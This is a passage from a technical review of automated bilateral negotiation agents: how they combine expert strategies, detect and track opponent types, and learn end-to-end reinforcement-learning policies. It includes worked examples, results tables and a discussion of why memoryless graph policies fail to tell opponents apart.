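In the other version, the experts' weighted votes decide each issue separately. Suppose three experts with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 advise the buyer to offer a price of 100 with delivery in one week, 100 with two weeks and 110 with three weeks. The price of 100 gets 0.6 of the vote, and three weeks gets 0.4, more than either other delivery time. The buyer therefore offers 100 with three weeks, an efficient deal that none of the experts suggested. But if the experts suggest 110 with one week, 110 with two weeks and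 100 with three weeks, the vote produces 110 with three weeks, which is worth 0.35 to the buyer, less than any of the three suggestions.

Güneş and colleagues tested both versions with the top five agents from ANAC 2015 as experts. The opponents included five leading agents from 2016, and each of the 14,400 sessions had three parties. Voting averaged 0.759, whether the experts had equal weights or weights based on past performance, which practically tied it with the best rival, YXAgent, at 0.758. Picking a suggestion at random averaged 0.721 or 0.727, depending on the weights.

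Both versions used the same experts, so the difference of about 0.03 comes from how they combined the advice. However, random picking ignores which opponent the agent faces, so the experiment doesn't show that mixing beats a switch based on a good classifier. Caduceus keeps the same weights for the whole session, so it adapts only as far as the individual experts do. Güneş and colleagues leave adjusting the weights to the opponent for future work.

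*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, though in a card game. An agent that used its counter-strategy either fully or not at all gained 0.034 on average over a safe equilibrium strategy, and did worse than the safe strategy against 3 of 24 opponents. A fixed mixture gained 0.227, and a mixture that depended on the agent's confidence gained 0.209. Neither mixture did worse than the safe strategy against any opponent. With perfect knowledge of the opponent, the gain would have been 1.169.

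### An opponent of no known type

Sengupta and colleagues' classifier has no category for unknown opponents, so its probabilities for the known types always add up to 1. The agent acts on the most probable type, even if it is barely more probable than the others. This often does little harm, and the agent did well against the seven ANAC agents, although none was a known type. A hardliner that never concedes is riskier because the classifier may label it Boulware, and a strategy trained to wait for a Boulware agent's late concessions could wait until the deadline.

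One remedy is to check how well the best label fits. Baarslag and colleagues describe a method by Hou that fits standard concession formulas to the opponent's offers on a single issue. If the best fit has a large error, the agent assumes that the opponent is reacting to its behaviour. This avoids relying on a poor fit, but the assumption may also be wrong.

*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) presents an algorithm that also learns a new response when it meets an unfamiliar strategy. The paper leaves faster learning to future work, and a negotiator with 40 rounds would need to learn very quickly. Sengupta and colleagues' reviewer can also add the new type, but only after the session.

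### An opponent that changes type

The classifier can eventually relabel an opponent that changes its behaviour, but old offers remain in the classifier's input for 20 rounds. Suppose a seller changes strategy after round 25 of 40. New offers outnumber old ones in the classifier's input only from round 36, which leaves the buyer four more rounds to respond.

A method that gives more weight to recent moves can react faster. Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, keep a running error for each known strategy. After each move, the error changes by

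(1 − p) − d, where d = α · Σ p_j(1 − p_j) + (1 − α) · (n − 1)/n

Here p is the probability of the observed move under the strategy, and the sum runs over all n possible moves. The term d allows for normal randomness, and α sets how strict the test is. The error stays between 0 and a threshold. When the error of the current assumed strategy reaches the threshold, the agent switches to the strategy with the lowest error and halves that error to avoid switching again too soon.

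Suppose a firm seller repeats its offer with probability 0.9 and concedes with probability 0.1. With α = 0.9, d is 0.212. Each repeated offer lowers the error by 0.112, and each concession raises it by 0.688. If the error starts at 0 and the threshold is 2, three concessions in a row trigger a switch. A lower threshold would detect a real change sooner but cause more false alarms.

Mridul and colleagues tested the method in a game in which two predators had to catch two prey on a grid. One predator periodically changed which prey it chased, and the other had to adjust. The method earned an average reward of 89.97, compared with 60.14 for a reinforcement-learned policy that didn't track its partner's behaviour. This was an easier task than bargaining, because the partner had only two strategies and the agent knew both.

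Other methods need more time. *Learning to Negotiate Optimally in Non-Stationary Environments*, by Narayanan and Jennings, models a price negotiation in which the opponent moves between known strategies with changing probabilities. The agent needs about 24 negotiations on average to learn these probabilities, so it can't learn them in a single session. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that some methods for detecting switches also assume that the opponent keeps the same strategy long enough for the agent to learn it.

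An opponent may also change in response to the agent. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) points out that a player can test a strategy only by using it, which shows the opponent what it does. If the opponent learns from this, the strategy will do worse next time than its past success suggests.

### A switch that makes earlier offers look inconsistent

Pure switching can turn a small change in the classifier's probabilities into a large change in the agent's demands. Suppose the buyer has opened with 100 and one week. The classifier then gives a probability of 0.55 that the seller is Boulware and 0.45 that it is tit-for-tat. The counter-strategy for Boulware suggests a target of 0.65, and the one for tit-for-tat suggests 0.95. The buyer follows the Boulware counter-strategy and offers 110 with one week. If the probabilities reverse in the next round, it goes back to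 100 with one week.

The seller may draw the wrong conclusion from this. Suppose it uses Hindriks and Tykhonov's Bayesian model with the same settings as before, and already knows that the buyer wants a low price and fast delivery. After the buyer's second offer, the model gives a probability of 0.70 that delivery matters more to the buyer than price, although price actually matters more. The buyer's third offer returns to its best outcome, but this doesn't correct the mistake. The seller might then offer faster delivery when a lower price would be better for both.

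Switching can also disrupt the buyer's own strategy. Each counter-strategy's input includes the agent's last three offers, and in training, that strategy made all three itself. Right after a switch, these offers come from the previous strategy and may form a pattern that rarely or never occurred in training. The switching rule does not correct for this.

Longer intervals between strategy changes would make such reversals rarer but also delay useful switches. Mixing avoids the jump in this example. If the weights β equal the classifier's probabilities, the buyer's target is 0.785 in the first case and 0.815 in the second, and the buyer offers 100 with two weeks in both.

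## How end-to-end policies learn to negotiate

Sengupta and colleagues' agent learns which utility to aim for, but fixed rules turn that target into an offer and determine when to accept. An end-to-end policy replaces these separate parts with a single neural network, which takes in information about the session so far and either chooses the next offer or accepts the opponent's. The designer doesn't specify a concession curve, a list of opponent types or an acceptance rule, so the policy will adapt to its opponent only if it learns to do so in training.

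### Negotiation as a reinforcement learning problem

At each turn, the agent receives an observation, such as the opponent's latest offer and the time left. It can accept or make any of the possible offers. The policy gives each of these actions a probability, and the agent draws one at random according to these probabilities. When the session ends, the agent receives a reward, usually the utility of the deal, or 0 if there is none. Training searches for the policy with the highest average reward over many sessions.

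The buyer cannot observe much of what determines its reward, especially the seller's preferences and strategy. Renting and colleagues therefore describe negotiation as a partially observable stochastic game. The state of such a game includes everything that affects what happens next, but each player sees only part of it and has to choose its actions based on that part.

This limits what a policy can learn. In the earlier example with equal numbers of conceders and hardliners, a policy that receives the same observations from both types can average at most 0.55, by always conceding. If the observations distinguish the types from the start, it can average 0.70. Including more of the session's history in the observation can help the policy tell the types apart.

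The learned policy also depends on the opponents it trained against. The seller is part of the buyer's environment, so a buyer policy that earns the most from one population of sellers may do badly against another.

### Learning from a reward at the end

A session can involve 40 decisions but only one reward, so training needs a way to judge each decision. Often the network also learns to estimate the reward from the current position. The advantage of an action is how much better the outcome is than this estimate. Suppose the buyer's estimate is 0.5 and it offers a price of 100 with delivery in three weeks. If the seller accepts, the buyer gets 0.7, so the advantage of the offer is 0.2.

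Renting and colleagues train their policy with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in small steps. It first collects a batch of sessions with the current policy π_k. It then looks for a new policy π that maximises the average, over all decisions in the batch, of

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), where r = π(a | o) / π_k(a | o)

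Here A is the advantage of taking action a after observation o, and r is the new probability of that action divided by the old one. The clip function limits r to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

Suppose the buyer's successful offer had a probability of 0.10 and ε is 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.12 increases this decision's contribution from 0.20 to 0.24, but raising it further adds nothing. If the advantage had been negative, cutting the probability below 0.08 would likewise bring no benefit. The limit matters because the batch shows how opponents responded to the old policy, which is weak evidence of how they would respond to a very different one.

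### Reducing the history to a few utilities

Early systems learned only part of the strategy. *RLBOA* (Bakker, Hammond and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent's bidding strategy and used standard components for the rest. The learned part receives five numbers: the time and the agent's own utility for each of the last two offers from each side. It sorts each utility into one of ten bins and the time into one of five, which gives about 50,000 possible inputs, few enough to store in a table.

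After its opening offer, the agent can move up one bin, move down one bin or stay in the same bin. It then uses a frequency model to pick the offer in that bin that seems best for the opponent. The agent accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as the one it would make next.

The table holds an estimate of the final utility for every combination of input and action. After each move, a method called Q-learning shifts the estimate for that combination 15% of the way towards the best estimate for the next input, or towards the actual utility if the session has ended. During training, the agent chooses a random action 10% of the time, so it also tries moves that currently look worse.

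Because the input consists of utilities, the same table works on any negotiation problem. However, very different offers can produce the same input. The buyer values a price of 120 with one week at 0.30 and 110 with three weeks at 0.35, so both fall in the same bin. If the seller switches from the second offer to the first, its own utility falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but the bidding policy's input does not change.

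In one experiment, Bakker and colleagues trained a policy against a single opponent on six problems at once. Against a Boulware agent, the policy settled down after about 40,000 sessions and averaged 0.88, which was 0.41 more than an agent that made random offers. In another experiment, they kept the problem fixed and trained one policy against four opponents. The table compares the two methods on the problem where the mixed training worked worst, which had 256 outcomes and strongly opposed interests. Each cell gives the agent's utility when it moved first and when it moved second:

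| Opponent | Trained against this opponent only | Trained against all four |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, short memory | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, longer memory | 0.73 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.00 |
| Linear conceder | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| Boulware | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 0.92 |

The policy trained against all four opponents learned to hold out for high utilities. Holding out is close to the best response to the two time-dependent agents, which concede whatever the buyer does, but a tit-for-tat agent concedes only after the buyer does. The policies trained against tit-for-tat alone had the same kind of input and did learn to reach deals. But mixed training did not always fail, since on four of the six problems the policy earned at least 0.63 against every opponent.

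The network in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2020) receives a summary of all the opponent's offers instead of the last two. The summary gives the best, average and standard deviation of the utilities offered. The network also receives the time and three numbers that describe the problem. If the seller's four offers are worth 0, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.7 to the buyer, the best is 0.7, the average 0.35 and the standard deviation about 0.25. These three figures would be the same if the seller became tougher by making the same offers in reverse order.

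The network uses these inputs to set the lowest utility the agent will offer or accept. This threshold feeds into a strategy template, which divides the session into phases and assigns a tactic to each. For instance, the agent might begin with Boulware offers and later look for efficient trades using a separate model of the opponent's preferences. In this version, the choice of tactics stays fixed after training. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, 2022) uses neural networks to set the tactics and their parameters too, so these can vary between negotiations. It also adds the utility of the opponent's latest offer to the input, which would distinguish the two sellers above.

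Both versions begin by imitating existing agents, to avoid a long period of poor play. To speed up learning further, Bagga and colleagues reward the threshold network during the session with the utility of each offer the agent receives. This could encourage stalling, since ten offers worth 0.35 bring a larger total reward than one immediate deal worth 0.7. They therefore discount rewards over time.

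### Keeping the offers but fixing the problem

An end-to-end policy has to choose actual offers, not just a target utility. *VeNAS* (Takahashi, Higa and colleagues, 2022) trains one network both to bid and to accept. But the network's set of possible actions grows with the number of outcomes, which makes learning difficult on large problems.

In *Reward-Based Negotiating Agent Strategies*, Higa, Fujita and colleagues avoid needing an output for every possible offer by having the network choose a value for each issue separately. With ten issues and five values each, there are almost ten million possible offers, but the network needs only 50 outputs to make them. Another output gives the probability of accepting.

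The network also receives the offers themselves instead of their utilities. Each issue is encoded as a list with one position for each possible value, with 1 for the value in the offer and 0 for the others. The offer of 100 with delivery in three weeks becomes (1, 0, 0) for price and (0, 0, 1) for delivery. The last two offers from each side and the time make 25 inputs. The inputs now show exactly how each side's offer changed, but only over those two turns.

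A policy that chooses each issue separately and at random can offer combinations it should avoid. Suppose the buyer's policy should offer either 100 with three weeks, worth 0.7 to the buyer, or 110 with one week, worth 0.65, with equal probability. Because it chooses price and delivery time separately, it has to give both prices and both delivery times equal probability, so half the time it will offer 100 with one week, worth 1, or 110 with three weeks, worth only 0.35. Higa and colleagues avoid this problem in testing by using a deterministic policy, which makes no random choices.

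They tested the method on seven problems against nine opponents: five simple agents and four former ANAC champions. The comparison included VeNAS with its original learning algorithm, and a version of RLBOA with a neural network in place of the table. The conventional agents' score is the average that the nine opponents earned against one another. Averaged over problems of similar size, the utilities were as follows:

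| Approximate number of outcomes | Conventional agents | RLBOA with a neural network | VeNAS | Higa and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The new method's advantage was greatest on the largest problems, where VeNAS often failed to learn to reach a deal. Across all problems, VeNAS had an agreement rate of 84.0%, compared with 99.9% for the new method.

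But Higa and colleagues trained a new policy for every combination of opponent and problem, and kept the best of ten training runs each time. The conventional agents had no such preparation. The results therefore show that reinforcement learning can find a good response to one known opponent on one known problem, but not that a single policy can adapt. Policies trained against opponents that conceded late held out until just before the deadline, and policies trained against opponents that hardly conceded tried to settle early, but these were separate networks.

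A trained policy can't be used for a negotiation with different issues or values, because its inputs and outputs match one particular list of them. Even a change in the buyer's preferences would require new training, because the network never receives the buyer's utility function and learns those preferences only from the rewards.

### A graph for problems of any size

Renting and colleagues' *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* removes this restriction. Their policy represents the negotiation problem as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. The graph has one node for each possible value, one for each issue and one head node for the whole negotiation. Links connect each value to its issue and each issue to the head. The buyer's problem has six value nodes, two issue nodes and one head node.

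Each node carries a few numbers, called features. An issue node's features are the number of values the issue has and how important the issue is to the agent. For the buyer, these are 3 and 0.7 for price, and 3 and 0.3 for delivery. The head node holds the number of issues and the fraction of the session that has passed.

The offers enter through the value nodes, which have five features each. Suppose that in the first four of 40 rounds, the seller has made the same offers of price and delivery time as before: (120, 3), (110, 3), (110, 3) and (100, 3). The buyer has offered (100, 1) three times and then (100, 2). The head node's features are 2 and 0.1, and the value nodes contain the following:

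| Value | Buyer's rating | In seller's last offer | In buyer's last offer | Share of seller's offers | Share of buyer's offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Price 110 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Price 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 week | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 weeks | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 weeks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These features include the agent's own preferences, so the same policy can represent buyers who want different things. They describe the opponent only by its latest offer and the counts, which are similar to those a frequency model uses. Renting and colleagues acknowledge that processing the full history with a recurrent network might have been better, but it would have made training much more demanding.

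### From graph to offer

The policy processes the graph with a graph attention network, a type of neural network in which each node repeatedly combines its own information with that of its neighbours. One layer computes a new description h_u of node u:

h_u = φ(x_u, Σ a(x_u, x_v) · ψ(x_v))

Here x_u is the current description of the node, initially its features, and the sum runs over its neighbours v. The functions φ and ψ are learned transformations, and the attention coefficient a(x_u, x_v) sets the weight of neighbour v. For example, the policy could learn to give "3 weeks" more weight when updating the delivery node because the seller keeps offering it.

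Information travels one link per layer, so it needs four layers to get from a delivery time to a price, through the delivery node, the head node and the price node. Renting and colleagues use four layers, just enough for the choice of a price to depend on which delivery times the seller has offered. After the last layer, 256 numbers describe each node.

The policy uses the head node's description to estimate the expected reward and to decide whether to accept. If it doesn't accept, it must choose a value for each issue. Another layer turns the description of each value node into a score, and the policy converts the scores within each issue into probabilities. For instance, if the three prices score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

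The same layer scores every value on every issue, so the policy can handle problems of any size. If the seller could also charge 130, that would add a node to the graph and a score to the policy's output, but no parameters to train. A problem with ten issues and five values for each needs only 61 nodes.

### The three experiments

Renting and colleagues trained each policy for 2 million steps. Each session had at most 40 rounds, with one step per round, so training covered at least 50,000 sessions. A late deal counted as much as an early one. PPO updated the policy after every batch of 6,000 steps. They repeated the training with 10 random seeds, since results can depend on the network's starting values and on chance during training. They then tested each of the 10 policies in 1,000 sessions.

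The first experiment compared the graph policy with a reproduction of Higa and colleagues' method on one fixed problem. Both trained against four simple opponents: a Boulware agent, a conceder, an agent that concedes at a constant rate, and one that makes random offers and accepts any offer worth more than 0.6 to it. The two methods performed about equally well, so the graph policy's greater flexibility did not noticeably hurt its performance on a problem that the older method could also handle.

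In the second experiment, every session used a new, randomly generated problem with between 200 and 1,000 outcomes, and the test problems had not appeared in training. The graph policy still did well against the same four opponents. This is the study's main achievement, because it shows that one end-to-end policy can negotiate on problems with different numbers of issues and values without further training.

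Doing well against these four agents is weak evidence that a policy adapts to its opponents. The three time-dependent agents all make better offers if the policy waits, and the agent that makes random offers will probably propose something good within 40 rounds. A policy could therefore do well against all four by holding out and accepting a good offer late in the session, without working out which opponent it faced.

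The third experiment added agents from ANAC 2022. The results chart in Renting's thesis lists 14 of them, including ChargingBoul and an agent based on MiCRO, which brings the total to 18 opponents. The problems were again random, and the policy was trained and tested against the same agents. Its results were much lower against every opponent, including the four simple ones it had handled well in the second experiment.

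The policy had trained against all 18 opponents, so unfamiliarity can't explain this drop. Renting and colleagues think it probably happened because the policy's design and its summary of past offers make it hard to learn what kind of opponent it faces. But the policy also had less practice against each opponent. If every opponent was equally likely, each simple agent appeared in about 6% of the training sessions, down from 25%, while total training steps stayed the same. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of less practice from the effect of more varied opponents.

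## Why these policies cannot tell opponents apart

Part of Renting and colleagues' explanation follows from how their policy works. The graph policy has no memory between turns, so it chooses each action from its current input alone. If two histories of offers produce the same input, the policy has to give each action the same probability after both, which computer scientists call aliasing.

The input contains the description of the problem, the agent's own preferences, each side's last offer, the share of each side's offers that included each value, and the time. It leaves out the order of the earlier offers and which offer was a reply to which.

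### Two sellers with the same record

Suppose the buyer and the seller have only five rounds to agree on price and delivery, and the buyer makes the first offer in each round. The buyer always asks for delivery in one week and the seller always asks for three. In the first four rounds, the buyer proposes the same prices to two different sellers:

| Round | Buyer | Matching seller | Clock-driven seller |
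|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The matching seller answers every price move with one of its own, while the clock-driven seller would have made the same offers whatever the buyer did. Before round 5 in both sessions, the buyer's last offer is 110 with one week and the seller's is 110 with three weeks. Each side has proposed each of its two prices half the time, and 80% of the session has passed. The graph policy therefore receives the same input in both sessions.

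The buyer can now concede by offering 110 with two weeks, or wait by repeating 110 with one week. If it concedes, the matcher gives way on delivery too, and they agree on 110 with two weeks. If it waits, the matcher repeats its own offer, and the buyer has to settle for 110 with three weeks. The clock-driven seller drops to its minimum utility of 0.3 in the last round. It would accept 110 with two weeks, which is worth 0.5 to it, but if the buyer waits, it offers 100 with two weeks. The buyer earns the following:

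| | Against the matcher | Against the clock-driven seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wait | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Better choice for each seller | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.675 |

A policy trained on both sellers learns whichever action earns more on average. Waiting earns 0.15 less than conceding against the matcher and 0.35 more against the clock-driven seller. If the two are equally common, waiting earns 0.10 more on average, so PPO makes waiting more likely after this input until the policy waits against both, averaging 0.60. If more than 70% of sellers were matchers, it would learn to concede to both and earn 0.35 less against each clock-driven seller than by waiting. Choosing at random between the two actions can't earn more on average than the better one.

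Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a general version of this for agents that bet on what will happen next. Suppose the buyer bets on whether the seller will lower its price if the buyer doesn't move. The probability is 80% after one history and 20% after another. A buyer that can distinguish the histories wins 80% of its bets. If the histories are equally common, a buyer that treats them alike wins 50% on average however it bets, which is 37.5% fewer wins.

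But aliasing doesn't always cause a loss. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that a policy can act correctly in every situation if and only if each group of situations that look alike to it has at least one action that is correct in all of them. If the clock-driven seller's minimum were 0.5, it would offer 110 with two weeks in the last round, and the buyer would gain nothing by waiting. Conceding would then be a best choice against both sellers, so the buyer wouldn't need to know which one it faced.

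### What the summary leaves out

The number of histories that produce the same input grows quickly with the number of offers. Suppose a seller has made 20 offers, ten at a price of 110 and ten at 120, and the last was at 110. The other 19 prices could have come in 92,378 different orders, including a single price cut halfway through and a regular alternation between the two prices. ChargingBoul classifies its opponents by comparing the earlier and later halves of their offers, but the graph policy can't make that comparison from totals.

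The counts also treat each issue separately, so they don't show which complete offers an agent has made. This matters against MiCRO, which took part in the third experiment and concedes only in response to new offers. According to *MiCRO Agent 2022* (de Jonge, 2022), MiCRO counts how many different offers each side has made. If it has already made more than its opponent, it repeats a randomly chosen earlier offer of its own.

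Suppose that in one session the buyer offers (100, 1) twice and then (110, 2) twice, where the second number is the delivery time in weeks. In another session, it offers (100, 1), (100, 2), (110, 1) and (110, 2). Its last offer and its counts are the same in both sessions. If it next offers (100, 2), the offer is new in the first session but a repetition in the second, and only a new offer raises MiCRO's count. The policy may be able to infer something from the seller's offers, but it has no direct record of what MiCRO responds to.

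*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that negotiate, lists what an agent needs to know to choose well against the benchmark's simulated opponents. The list includes a belief about the opponent's hidden characteristics and the opponent's current and previous offers. It also includes how fast, how rigidly and how much the agent has conceded, because the simulated opponents react to this. The graph policy receives the opponent's current offer but not the previous one, and its counts reveal little about the pace of its own concessions.

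### Where the limit ends

The same summary can distinguish many opponents. If a seller has made the same offer for 20 rounds, each value in that offer has a share of 1. If the seller has steadily lowered its price, the shares are spread over several prices. A policy can therefore learn to treat a static hardliner and a conceder differently.

Aliasing may also be temporary. In a 40-round session, the buyer in the example could repeat its offer for a few more rounds. Only the clock-driven seller would change its offer, and the change would appear in the input. The buyer could then wait if it faced this seller and concede if it faced the other. Aliasing hurts the buyer in the example because the five-round limit forces it to commit before it can tell which seller it faces.

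A policy can use its own offers as a kind of memory. Before round 4, the inputs in the two sessions still differ, because the matcher has just gone back up to 120 while the other seller has just come down to 110. If the buyer asked for delivery in two weeks in round 4 only against the matcher, that offer would remain in its counts, and the inputs before round 5 would differ too. This would be hard to learn, though, because the offer is useless as a reminder until later decisions depend on it, and the policy can't learn to use the reminder until it starts making that offer.

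Gaghi, in *Learning a Latent Representation of the Opponent in Automated Negotiation*, built a more direct channel, in which the policy outputs a number along with its target utility and receives that number back at the next turn. Its other inputs are the time and the difference between the two sides' concessions. The trained agent behaved somewhat like tit-for-tat, conceding a little to opponents that conceded and nothing to those that didn't. The difference in concessions alone could explain this, and Gaghi could not determine what the extra number represented. Either way, a learned policy with only three inputs responded to how its opponent bargained. Chang's networks also switched their bidding and acceptance behaviour against simple opponents.

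Renting and colleagues write in their results that adapting to opponents is "currently impossible", but in their conclusion they call the policy's adaptivity limited and say that opponent-specific behaviour is probably difficult to learn. The conclusion is more accurate, because adaptation is impossible only where two histories give the same input but require different actions. The low scores in the third experiment can't establish a wider impossibility, since a policy may also fail to learn a distinction that its input allows.

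### Other reasons for the low scores

Aliasing can lower a policy's score, but it did not necessarily cause the drop in the third experiment. The simplest alternative explanation is that the competition agents are tougher. MiCRO is hard to exploit, and de Jonge showed in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* that it outperformed the strongest entrants from four earlier competitions. ChargingBoul did better against the graph policy than any other opponent, with an average utility of about 0.96 according to Shymanski. A failed session gives ChargingBoul 0 and a deal gives it at most 1, so at least about 96% of sessions must have ended in a deal, mostly on terms close to its favourite outcome. The policy's problem against ChargingBoul was therefore that it gave in, not that sessions ended in deadlock.

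The policy also did worse against the four simple agents. These agents hadn't changed, so tougher opponents don't directly explain the drop. Training on all 18 agents together must have changed how the policy treated the simple ones. Aliasing could have this effect. If the policy learned to settle early with ChargingBoul and couldn't distinguish it from a simple Boulware agent, it would settle early with the Boulware agent too and miss that agent's late concessions.

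The policy also practised less with each opponent, which could have lowered these scores. If every session lasted all 40 rounds, it trained for only about 2,800 sessions against each opponent, whereas Bakker and colleagues' much simpler policy needed about 40,000 against a single Boulware agent. Each PPO update could have used as few as eight sessions per opponent, all on different random problems. Renting and colleagues also reduced the learning rate during training, so even if the policy stopped improving towards the end, that would not show it had learned all it could.

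The policy learned well in the second experiment, even though there too it received its reward only at the end of the session. A late reward matters more when a good deal requires a long series of refusals. PPO evaluates each decision partly by the final reward and partly by the network's predictions along the way, and a parameter λ sets the balance. With Renting and colleagues' value of 0.95, the final reward of a 40-round session has a weight of only 14% in evaluating the first decision, and the predictions make up the rest.

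These predictions come from the same input as the actions, so aliasing affects them too. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) illustrates this with two dark rooms, one of which contains treasure. The agent knows which side it is on before it enters, so it can always choose correctly. But once it is inside, both rooms look the same. A prediction method that uses only the current observation gives both rooms the same average value, and then gives the two starting positions equal values, even though walking straight in leads to the treasure from only one of them.

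*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) measures how much such errors can matter in a simple control problem with one hidden variable. The best policy without memory performs 10.4% worse than the ideal controller, but the expected updates of a standard learning algorithm lead to a policy that performs 35% worse than that best memoryless policy. In PPO experiments, giving the network the last 32 observations made little difference, while raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 removed most of the shortfall. Gözel's calculations show that the problem is still almost as bad at λ = 0.95, though the safe value depends on how long the hidden variable's influence lasts. An opponent's strategy usually influences the whole session, so Renting and colleagues' policy could have a similar problem. But bargaining differs greatly from this control problem, and nobody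 has measured the effect there.

### Learning to hold out

Renting and colleagues themselves suggest another cause. Many competition agents play a game of chicken, and the policy has to make many refusals that seem pointless before it can find out that holding out pays. ChargingBoul's default target follows the usual time-dependent curve, with e = 0.1 and a minimum of 0.5. In a 40-round session, it falls as follows:

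| Round | 10 | 20 | 30 | 36 | 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul's target | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

An agent that refuses for 30 rounds sees almost no improvement. If it has a 10% chance of accepting at each turn, it reaches round 39 in fewer than 2% of sessions. PPO can also reward a policy for keeping its choices random, but Renting and colleagues gave this bonus a weight of only 0.001, so it did little to keep the policy trying refusals once accepting seemed better. But against an opponent that concedes at a constant rate, each extra round of waiting tends to bring a better offer, so a policy can gradually learn to wait.

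This fits ChargingBoul's score of 0.96, since its default target is still that high at round 31. The policy probably settled before ChargingBoul made its main concessions, and it might have done so even if its input had identified the opponent. But too little exploration would not by itself explain the drop against the simple agents either, because the policy had already learned to bargain well with them in the second experiment.

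### Experiments that would settle the question

Renting and colleagues say that their offer encoding "likely" limits what the policy can learn about opponents. They then state that this limited adaptivity causes the low scores, which Renting softens to "may well cause" in the thesis. Neither version includes an experiment that isolates the cause. The paper's code is public, so other researchers could run one.

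The most direct test is to give the policy the opponent's identity, using one extra input for each of the 18 opponents. If its scores against the simple agents then recovered, it had probably been unable to identify them. If they stayed low, the cause would more likely be too little training. A second test would give the opponent's identity only to the part of the network that predicts the reward. The policy would still choose its actions without this information, so any improvement would come from better predictions during training.

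Even if knowing the opponent's identity helped, the policy's failure to tell opponents apart might not come from the encoding. Several hardliners can make the same offers for most of a session, and during that time the full history distinguishes them no better than the summary does. To test the encoding, researchers would have to give the policy every offer in order, for instance with a recurrent network. They could compare it with the same network trained on histories in which the earlier offers are shuffled. Shuffling keeps the counts and the last offers but destroys the order, so the difference in scores would show how much the order helps. Renting considers using the full history promising but writes only that it could "potentially" enable the policy to adapt.

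An earlier student project came close to this test, with discouraging results. Agrawal (2022), in *Improving a Reinforcement Learning Negotiating Agent’s Performance by Extracting Information*, trained PPO agents against 17 opponents and tested them against ten others. The agents received the utilities of the opponent's most recent offers and chose target utilities for both sides:

| Input | Agent's utility | Opponent's utility |
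|---|---|---|
| Last 3 offers | 0.779 | 0.530 |
| Last 5 offers | 0.725 | 0.437 |
| Last 50 offers | 0.665 | 0.435 |
| Last 3 offers and 12 summary statistics | 0.811 | 0.794 |

Versions given more history scored lower, possibly because the larger input made learning harder. The summary statistics mainly benefited the opponents, and versions with fewer of these statistics scored between 0.622 and 0.802. But Agrawal trained each version only five times, and the results varied so much between training runs that the differences in the agents' own utility may be due to chance. The agents also received the utilities of offers instead of the offers themselves, and had no recurrent network to process these utilities in order.

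Testing the effect of practice is simpler. Nine million training steps would give each of the 18 opponents as much practice as each of the four had in the second experiment. If the scores against the simple agents recovered with the encoding unchanged, reduced practice per opponent would explain much of the drop. Raising λ to 1 should be tested in a separate experiment, because otherwise it would be unclear which change caused a recovery.

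Researchers could test whether ChargingBoul is simply too tough by training a policy against it alone, which removes the need to identify the opponent. They could then compare the policy's earnings with those of a scripted buyer that refuses every offer until round 39. If the scripted buyer earned much more, a better response existed and the policy failed to find it.

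## Giving a learned policy a memory or an opponent model

Several changes could help a learned policy tell its opponents apart. Renting singles out one as promising, which is to give the policy the full history of offers through a recurrent network or a transformer.

### A memory of every offer

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from one turn to the next. At turn t it computes

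h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t)

where o_t is the new observation and f is a learned function. The policy then bases its action on h_t instead of on o_t alone.

A hidden state of just one number can be enough to distinguish the matching seller from the clock-driven seller, even though the two gave the graph policy identical inputs before round 5. Suppose the number starts at 0. It rises by 1 if both sides concede on price in the same round, or if both take back a concession. It falls by 1 if one side concedes while the other takes back a concession, and it stays the same if either side repeats its price.

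| Round | Buyer's price | Matching seller's price | Hidden state | Clock-driven seller's price | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 1 | 120 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | 2 | 110 | −1 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 3 | 110 | −1 |

The buyer can now concede on delivery if the number is positive and wait otherwise, which raises its average from 0.60 to 0.675.

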